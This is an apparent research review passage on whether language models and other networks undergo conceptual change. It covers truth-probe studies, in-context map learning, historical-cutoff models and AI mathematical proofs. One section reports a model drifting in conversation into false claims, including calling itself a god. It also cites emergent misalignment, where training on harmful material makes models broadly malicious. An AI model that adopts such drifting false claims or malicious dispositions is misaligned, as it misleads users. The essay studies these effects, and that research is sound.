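Here *q* is a question, *a*⁺ is its factual answer and *a*⁻ is its non-factual one. The probe's score φ is higher when the activations look more like those for a factual answer. The sum is over all the questions, so a negative margin means non-factual answers score higher overall.

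The two questions and the scores below are invented for an imaginary conversation in which a model comes to claim that houseplants are telepathic.

| Invented question | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can houseplants read thoughts? | No (factual) | 2 | −1 |
| | Yes (non-factual) | −3 | 2 |
| Do houseplants lack a brain? | Yes (factual) | 1 | 0.5 |
| | No (non-factual) | −1 | 1.5 |

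Before the conversation, the margin is (2 + 3) + (1 + 1) = 7. Afterwards it is (−1 − 2) + (0.5 − 1.5) = −4, so the answers have flipped. If the conversation had lowered all four scores by the same amount, the margin would have stayed at 7. But a sum can hide differences between questions, because one large flip could outweigh several answers that didn't flip.

### What flipped and what stayed

The researchers tested the new probe on two main conversations. In one, from an earlier publication, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some religious traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The second topic was useful because it is less debatable which answers are factual.

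In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic started positive and became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
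| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The effect extended beyond the exact topic. After Gemma had supposedly called itself a god, it also got worse at answering questions about what it is, such as whether it is a large language model.

Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had produced them, and the margin still flipped. A similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself gave much the same result. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the margin soon swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

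Fiction had a much weaker effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations. So it seems to matter whether the model appears to have made the strange claims in its own voice.

The shift was also partly reversible. The researchers added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user said the model was being evaluated and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin then moved much of the way back but stayed negative.

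Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to influence its output. They found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" without any earlier conversation. Adding the same direction after the chakras conversation made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely.

The evidence comes from a few conversations and mostly from one family of models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker flip, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B, from another company, also showed the opposite-day effect, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the researchers to test the rest.

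### Words arranged on a map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid, in which each step goes to a neighbouring square, but never showed it the grid itself. The model had to predict a word that could come next.

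After about a thousand words, the model usually succeeded. The researchers then averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, and the plot looked like the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring in a later layer.

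Park and colleagues measured the change using the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. If two neighbours move from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, their contribution falls from 4 to 1. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggested that the model first learned the map and then used it.

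A model can keep the old arrangement alongside the new one. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the next two showed the shuffled order. The model nevertheless learned to predict the shuffled neighbours well.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid but offered a simpler explanation. A model can predict a valid next word by looking up what followed the current word earlier. Two kinds of attention head make this possible: previous-token heads, which copy information from one word to the next, and induction heads, which find what came after an earlier occurrence of the current word. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest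 previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%. Disabling 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

Previous-token heads could also produce the map as a side effect. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so these heads mix each word's activations with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each word's vector. This single step produced a clear grid. But this mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, where these heads are active from the start.

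The model may still use the map. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) found that removing the three directions that best captured the map reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions made no difference. But those directions may also carry information about the previous word, so the model might be using that information rather than the map.

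In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in separate sets of directions. When they copied late activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. They conclude that the model both infers the structure and copies earlier pairs. The activation experiment is weaker evidence for inference than it seems, because the activations came from a prompt where the model could have seen those pairs.

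If the model had formed new concepts for the words, it should be able to reason with them. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). After showing the model a random walk on the grid, they gave it examples that paired words with the words two squares below them, then asked it to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right at most about 40% of the time, although their activations reflected the grid. They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't too hard. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, could often handle words arranged in a line but failed on grids.

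Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert", meaning that a researcher can read them but the model can't use them for a new task. On Carey's two-factor account, these representations lack most of the inferential role that a concept needs. The shuffled order of the days also looks more like a temporary code than a new understanding of Monday.

### Changed concept, role or faulty probe?

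Even if Lampinen's probe does measure what Gemma treats as true, the flip would still look more like a change of belief than a change of concept, because the same direction continued to separate true from false answers to generic questions, and only certain answers moved along it. Similarly, someone who comes to believe in chakras has new beliefs about the body but not a new concept of truth. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes changes in context in this way. It treats a model's state as a set of probabilities over a fixed conceptual space, in that case one of emotions, and tracks how the probabilities change as a story unfolds.

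Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model is playing a role. They draw on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which proposed describing a chatbot's apparent deception and self-awareness as the behaviour of a character. The two-sided argument supports this reading, since a mind doesn't normally change its beliefs each time the other side speaks. The weak effect of stories also fits, because in a story the model is the author rather than a character.

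In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found what role-play might look like inside a network. They told Llama-3.1-8B either to be honest or to lie, and calculated the direction from false to true statements separately in each case. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to diverge at about the ninth of the 32 layers, and were almost opposite in late layers. The model apparently worked out the true answer first and then reversed it. The same pattern appeared when the model had to agree with a user's mistakes, and when it had to judge left and right from another person's position, which involves no falsehood.

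Lampinen and colleagues did not find this sequence. In their conversations, the answers had already flipped in the first layers where the probe worked reliably, about a third of the way through the network. Their probe may have missed an earlier, unflipped stage, or a long conversation may affect the model differently from an instruction to lie.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the role-play reading more directly. They had models play historical figures and measured how the models represented claims the figures would have believed but we now know are false. One such claim, for Darwin, was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. The prompted models played their characters convincingly, but the models' representations of the false claims hardly moved towards those of true claims.

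Even training a model on a character's answers changed little. The character's false beliefs moved by only 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, and the models defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. The shifts were larger when Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on harmful material until they became broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Falsehoods about historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the models defended false claims 56% of the time.

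These results suggest that a model can play a role without much change in what it represents as true, but they make it harder to explain why the margin reversed in Lampinen and colleagues' study. Sturgeon and colleagues measured plain statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured the model's own "Yes" or "No". This difference could explain only part of the reversal, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with statements in the model's turn. The models and the prompts also differed, and the two probes may measure different things.

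Two papers give independent reasons to doubt such probes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond sensibly to context. For example, a probe should rate "the children are wet" as more likely after "four children are playing in some water". The probes generally did respond to relevant sentences, but they often responded to unrelated sentences and even random characters too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a related problem, which is that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona they have adopted.

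Role-play and a faulty probe can both be part of the explanation. If Gemma is playing a believer in chakras, and the probe detects what the current speaker would accept, the margin will flip without any change in Gemma's own view of chakras, if it has one. This seems the most likely account of the results so far. It explains the two-sided argument, and it could be true even if the opposite-day training left some of the role's influence in place.

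Researchers could distinguish between the readings by using a new probe and changing the task. They could train the probe on many topics and roles, always labelling answers by their actual truth, and then test it on chakra questions it had never seen. If it sorted those answers correctly both before and after the conversation, the model would still have the information, and the original probe would have been measuring something else. The researchers could then end the role-play without deleting the conversation and ask for ordinary help, such as how to treat an infected wound. A model that had only been playing a role should give normal advice. If the model brought chakras into the treatment, and the new probe's classifications had also flipped, a change of belief would be more plausible. To show a change of concept, the researchers would also need evidence that the model had reorganised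 a whole group of connected judgements about bodies, energy and illness, and could use the new organisation to solve new problems.

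## Can machines make the conceptual changes that scientists make?

People already had most of the concepts that researchers have found in neural networks. AlphaZero came to represent king safety, for example, and the small network that learned to add on a clock represented numbers with sines and cosines, which mathematicians have used for centuries. Black's distinction between heat and temperature was different, because he couldn't have learned it from other chemists.

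### Learning, inventing and reorganising

In *The Next Fourier Transform*, the mathematician Fanelli (2026) distinguishes three achievements. In representation learning, a system finds a way to encode its data that helps with some task. Representation invention produces variables or relations that are new to a field, in a form other people can use. A representational revolution changes how the field's problems relate to one another. The network that learned sines and cosines achieved only representation learning.

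An old idea can transform a field that has never used it, so a revolution doesn't require an invention. Fanelli therefore wants anyone who claims an idea is new to specify whether it is new to the prompt, the conversation, one field or mathematics as a whole. Only an idea new to mathematics as a whole counts as an invention without qualification.

The main example is Fourier analysis. If you pull a guitar string at one point, it forms a triangle with a sharp corner. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli argued that a string's motion is a sum of smooth waves, but mathematicians had no settled way to explain how smooth waves could add up to a corner. Joseph Fourier's later work on heat helped to make such sums a general tool:

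*f*(*x*) = *b*₁ sin(π*x*/*ℓ*) + *b*₂ sin(2π*x*/*ℓ*) + *b*₃ sin(3π*x*/*ℓ*) + …

Here *ℓ* is the length of the string, and the numbers *b* give the amount of each wave. On a string, the third wave vibrates three times as fast as the first. If *f* is instead the temperature along a rod whose ends stay at zero, the third wave fades nine times as fast as the first. Someone who can break a shape into waves can therefore solve both problems in much the same way.

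Fanelli describes such changes by the cost *c*(*P* → *Q*) of carrying a way of thinking from problem *P* to problem *Q*. An innovation changes this cost by

Δ(*P*, *Q*) = *c*(*P* → *Q*) after − *c*(*P* → *Q*) before

Suppose the cost of applying ideas about strings to heat falls from 8 to 2, so Δ = −6. If we count any change of at least 3 as substantial, this one qualifies. A revolution also requires substantial changes across a large enough share of a chosen family of problems, and enough of those changes must last. Even a difficult proof would leave the costs unchanged if it settled one problem and helped with no others.

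These numbers are invented, and Fanelli says the costs have no natural scale. The family of problems must also be chosen in advance, because otherwise anyone could pick the problems that make a favourite innovation look revolutionary.

There would be good evidence that an AI system can make this kind of conceptual change if it recognized that several problems are all hard because of how people represent them, and then found a better representation without being told which one to use. The new representation should make several of those problems easier, and people should be able to use it on further problems. This evidence would not depend on whether the system has anything like a feeling of insight.

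### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can make excellent predictions without learning the concepts a scientist would use. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same force explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

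Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, on simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law. They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe to examine how the trained network extrapolates from a little new data. If the network had something like Newton's concept of force, it should need only a few examples of forces to predict others correctly. To find the law behind its predictions, the researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data.

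The network predicted the planets' paths accurately, but its forces followed a nonsensical law. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that the network produced different wrong laws for different solar systems. This is evidence that the network didn't have correct concepts other than Newton's. Physicists can also do mechanics with energy in place of force, but they can calculate the force from how the energy depends on distance, and would get the same law everywhere.

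Transformers in general may not have this limitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the network's failure in inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training favour. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the ellipse without representing force. If it were given only the last two or three positions, it would have too little of the curve to continue, and would predict better by working out how the planet's velocity is changing, which depends on the force.

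*EurekaBench* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI agents that run long series of experiments and propose mechanisms to explain the results, in areas such as plasma physics and ice-shelf flow. The agents' mechanisms predicted data more accurately than human scientists' mechanisms but yielded far fewer scientific insights. The second finding is less certain because insights are harder to score than predictions.

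Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest that systems that only predict may be unable to have a scientific revolution. Kuhn held that a revolution follows a crisis in a theory. But a network without an explicit theory has nothing that could be in crisis, and its engineers can only train it further. This argument seems right for a system that forecasts the weather but less convincing for a language model, which can state a theory and list the results that conflict with it.

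### Training a model on old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a test of this kind, and argued that a machine's ability to reproduce the most celebrated human discoveries would be a strong signal of superintelligence.

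Some of the work was already done by 1911. Einstein had developed special relativity, and by 1907 he had the idea that the effects of gravity are locally the same as those of acceleration. Hermann Minkowski worked out special relativity's four-dimensional geometry in 1908. The system would still have to work out that matter curves this geometry, and find the equations for that curvature.

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge has only a causal link to the question. Several researchers and teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made GPT-1900 for a project called Machina Mirabilis. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library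 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford used 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

Luo and colleagues compared the three. They asked the chat-trained versions about historical events, and counted an answer if it added something correct to the description in the question. They also gave the base models multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing would get about 25% right.

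| Model | Weights | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 77.4% on the science questions.

### Checking for leaks

A model can pass the discovery test by accident if its training text includes later knowledge. Old books often contain modern additions such as introductions and library notes, and some documents have the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks to the series *Mineral resources of the United States*. The date filter let later volumes through because the series began in 1882, and one of them mentioned the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights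 Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

Questions about events after a model's cutoff can reveal leaks, but only if the model retains facts from its training text. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model with a cutoff of 1875, showed no leaks, but it had also retained almost nothing about events before 1875.

Another check measures how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model, in bits per byte. Each extra bit halves the probability the model assigns to the text. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events before 1913 and 1.604 for later ones. Over a description of 100 letters and spaces, the difference adds up to about 37 bits, which makes the later description over 100 billion times less likely under the model.

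A rise in surprise is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than this number makes it seem. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, whose surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff. Surprise also rose for a model whose training collection contained the history used in the test. The check roughly measures how much text about a period a model was trained on, so a few stray documents would hardly affect it. Talkie's surprise also rises after 1930, yet Levine and colleagues found that it has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

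This matters for a test of discovery because a single leaked article on relativity could give away the answer without affecting either check. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some data from after 1900. Hla also made versions from a stricter base model. But according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics reasoning versions build on a model that had further training on physics texts up to 1905. Those texts could include Planck's law of heat radiation, which dates from 1900.

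Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern language model, to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an early version of Talkie answered in lists like those on websites. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by allowing only answers whose words came from an old source text, apart from common words such as "the" and "this".

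### What happened when models tried

Hla gave his model evidence that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. This evidence included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by treating light as separate packets of energy. Zhang, summarising a report in *Nature*, writes that the model once suggested light breaks up into many independent pulses. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead to general relativity. The model's output was occasionally interesting, but it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting them.

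The answer about pulses is suggestive, but it isn't close to quantum theory. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, so the idea was already in old books. Einstein's explanation also linked the energy of each packet to the light's frequency, so it could predict new measurements. Anyone who gives a model the lift experiment has already done part of the conceptual work.

Hla also trained versions of GPT-1900 with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. He trained one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, to explain why its old physics failed to account for such results. This might teach a model to look for faults in its concepts, but whoever designs the rewards knows which explanations turned out to be right, so the rewards can contain hints.

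Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail such tests for a deeper reason. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy says they have no mechanism for abduction, which means proposing a new explanation. Zahavy thinks Einstein needed abduction because neither induction nor deduction could have given him his starting assumptions. Induction finds a general rule from many examples, and Einstein had few observations to generalise from. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and his deductions began with those assumptions.

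The failures so far are weak evidence for this claim. A model that gets most school science questions wrong would be unlikely to discover relativity even if it were capable of abduction. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found a related weakness in models trained only on old text. These models did best when scored on the probability they assigned to authentic answers from the period, but did much worse than commercial models when they had to write answers themselves.

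Larger historical models would give a fairer test, but the supply of old text is limited. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind the best models of 2026. In an easier test, they showed models like Talkie a few example programs and had them write new ones. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, Talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, which suggests that it had some understanding of how to reverse an operation.

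Fanelli has a different objection, that rediscovering relativity would only show that a system can recover a known idea. A stronger test would use new families of problems that become much easier once someone stops representing them in the obvious way. Nobody would tell the system that it needed a new representation.

### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have done much better in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had conjectured that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the orbit study, told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress, because the model introduced some small new abstractions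 and did not just search by brute force. But he also said that it drew on ideas already in the literature, and contrasted this with Einstein.

The contrast may be too sharp. General relativity relies on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann developed in the 1850s. Einstein combined it with a new principle about gravity. In Fanelli's terms, he brought an existing representation into a field that hadn't used it, and the result was still revolutionary.

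AI can find a result before there is a concept that explains it, as happened with the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It holds that if a certain determinant calculated from a map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample that was hard to understand at first. Later work explained it in geometric terms and generalised it. The counterexample settled the conjecture, and the later explanation gave other mathematicians something they can use on new problems.

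In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues wrote that no AI had yet made a discovery by successfully using a new principle or inventing a new mathematical framework. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new.

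A unique game consists of many unknowns and many rules about pairs of them. Suppose each unknown is a digit from 0 to 9. A rule might be that *y* is 3 more than *x*, wrapping around from 9 to 0, so choosing *x* determines *y*. If all the rules can hold at once, the game is easy to solve. You guess one digit, use the rules to work out the others, and try a different digit if you reach a contradiction. But if even the best solution breaks 1% of the rules, following one of those rules can make every digit you work out afterwards wrong.

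The conjecture is that for any small positive numbers *ε* and *δ*, if each unknown can take enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the rules can hold together from games in which at most a fraction *δ* can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that seem to have none. Proving the conjecture therefore requires showing how to turn any problem in that class into a unique game of the right kind, and a new construction can help with this.

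There is a good case that the proof contains a new concept. Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts well, so her judgement is strong evidence that the construction was new to mathematics and not just to the model. The proof has a formal version that a computer can check, so the construction can be defined step by step from concepts mathematicians already had. Researchers had those concepts for over twenty years without reaching this one. Most concepts that human mathematicians have invented can also be defined from earlier ones, so although a follower of Fodor might say that nothing new became expressible, that isn't a reason to treat the AI's construction differently.

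It is less clear that the proof reorganised anything. A construction can work in one proof without becoming something that people think with. Khot had supplied the question, and complexity theorists had already worked out much of what would follow from a positive answer. For example, they knew that if the conjecture was true, it would be NP-hard to beat the standard method for dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The proof turns such results into theorems, but the connections between the problems were already known. In Fanelli's terms, Khot's conjecture therefore reorganised more than the proof has so far. That could change if mathematicians find that the construction also works on problems it wasn't made for, but by early December they had only had the proof for two months.

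## Why is conceptual change hard to measure?

Mathematicians can wait to see whether the Unique Games construction changes how they think about other problems. People who study a child or a neural network usually have to rely on less direct signs, such as test answers, probe scores and features. Any of these can suggest a conceptual change that didn't happen, or fail to show one that did.

### Questions in the old vocabulary

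Suppose the Florentine experimenters had examined one of Black's students. They would have asked for the degree of heat in various bodies, and the student could have answered by reading a thermometer. For melting ice and the water around it, the student would have given the same number as any Florentine. The examiners would not have learned that the student also had a concept of the quantity of heat, because they asked nothing about it.

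Probes have a similar limitation. Probes for Stockfish's material imbalance score became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers, but they couldn't show what had replaced the score, if anything had.

The result can also depend on which stage of a mind's development we use to measure the others. When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to Pythia-1B's activations from step 1,000, it ranked "are" above "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", while the model's own readout at that step still ranked "is" higher. Someone who used only the final readout might wrongly conclude that the model could already give the correct answer at step 1,000.

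Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but they can miss rare ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A network may use a new concept only rarely at first, so an autoencoder could easily miss it.

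Planting known features is also a good remedy, because it shows researchers how rare a feature must be before their method misses it. They can also look for successes that the old concepts don't explain. For example, the Florentines might have noticed that Black's student could predict how much ice a pound of boiling water would melt, which nobody can work out from thermometer readings alone.

### One behaviour, several concepts

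In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as", and any of the meanings can be made to fit the answers by translating that phrase differently. Quine concluded that no amount of behaviour could settle which translation is right.

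An observer of conceptual change usually has an easier task, because only a few candidate concepts are plausible and they often predict different answers to some questions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. One-layer models added perfectly within the range they had trained on but failed on the longer numbers. When larger models of the same size were trained from different random seeds, they often fell into two groups, one that could add 40-digit numbers and one that did badly. Tests on shorter sums alone would not have shown that only some of these models had a general method for adding.

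Researchers should therefore choose questions for which the candidates imply different answers. With a network, they can also alter a feature and check whether the related answers change as one candidate predicts. These tests can rule out the candidates that people had reason to believe, but they don't refute Quine, since someone can always invent another candidate that fits all the results.

### Which later feature is the old one?

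Anyone who claims that a concept changed has to identify it before and after the change. A historian can follow the word "heat" from Florence to Glasgow, or follow whatever thermometers measured, and that choice partly determines what change the historian finds.

Matching is also hard within a single neural network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two dictionaries to one layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its counterpart's direction was within about 45 degrees of its own. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a larger dictionary fitted to Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

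Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar feature. If the two dictionaries had come from different checkpoints, a researcher might have concluded that the network had lost one set of concepts and gained another.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and a different design. They also question a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind had started all the dictionaries used in that study from the same seed, which may explain much of the agreement.

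Features that fail to match may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted 96 dictionaries to one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were more often about punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. Similarly, two surveyors can each locate any town on a plain even if one measures along north and east and the other along north-east and north-west.

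The best remedy is to fit several dictionaries at each checkpoint and use the features that keep reappearing. Researchers should also measure how many features fail to match between two dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint. If 58% fail to match there and 63% fail to match between two checkpoints, only the extra five percentage points could be evidence that the network changed.

A crosscoder avoids separate dictionaries, but it has its own bias. In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study how parliamentary language changed between 1803 and 2026. They warn that the common penalty on feature strength can shrink a shared feature more in one period than in others, so that it seems to belong to only some periods. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this kind when they followed features through training. To check for this error, Bhatia and colleagues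 test whether a feature's direction still helps to explain the activations in periods where the feature seems to have disappeared.

### When a gradual change looks sudden

Suppose the answer to a question has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 0.5, the whole answer will be right 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 this rises to 11%, and at 0.95 to 60%. Someone who counted only fully correct answers would see almost no progress and then a leap.

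This arithmetic is central to a debate about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In three-digit addition, a striking case, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025).

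*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such leaps mostly come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its accuracy on answers of *L* tokens is about *p*ᴸ. If each answer in the addition figures had three digits, and the models got each digit right independently, their accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. This is fairly steady progress, because the second model is only about twice the size of the first, while the third is more than 13 times the size of the second.

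When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly instead of in leaps. They also tested the models on more questions and found that the small ones, which had seemed to have no ability, had low but better-than-chance accuracy. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, had appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

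Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Some sudden gains also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on two multiple-choice tests during training. This probability rose noticeably only after the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level.

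Zhao and colleagues think both sides have missed the role of chance. They replaced the last layers of a small language model with random weights and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. The groups stayed distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss. In the addition experiment, the proportion of successful models rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden leap or smooth progress, depending on which group each model happened to fall into.

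This account is the most convincing so far because the researchers could observe the whole range of outcomes. But they used small models, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of the largest ones to see whether the same is true of them.

Sudden learning can also look gradual. If a network learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average loss will fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated the loss into changes shared by groups of similar examples, and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that the overall curve had hidden.

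How suddenly performance improves is only weak evidence of whether concepts have been reorganised. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is better than using one score, although these two would probably change together anyway when a model starts to produce real words. It is more informative to identify the internal method behind an ability, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition on a clock, and then see when that method developed.

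### Patterns in noise

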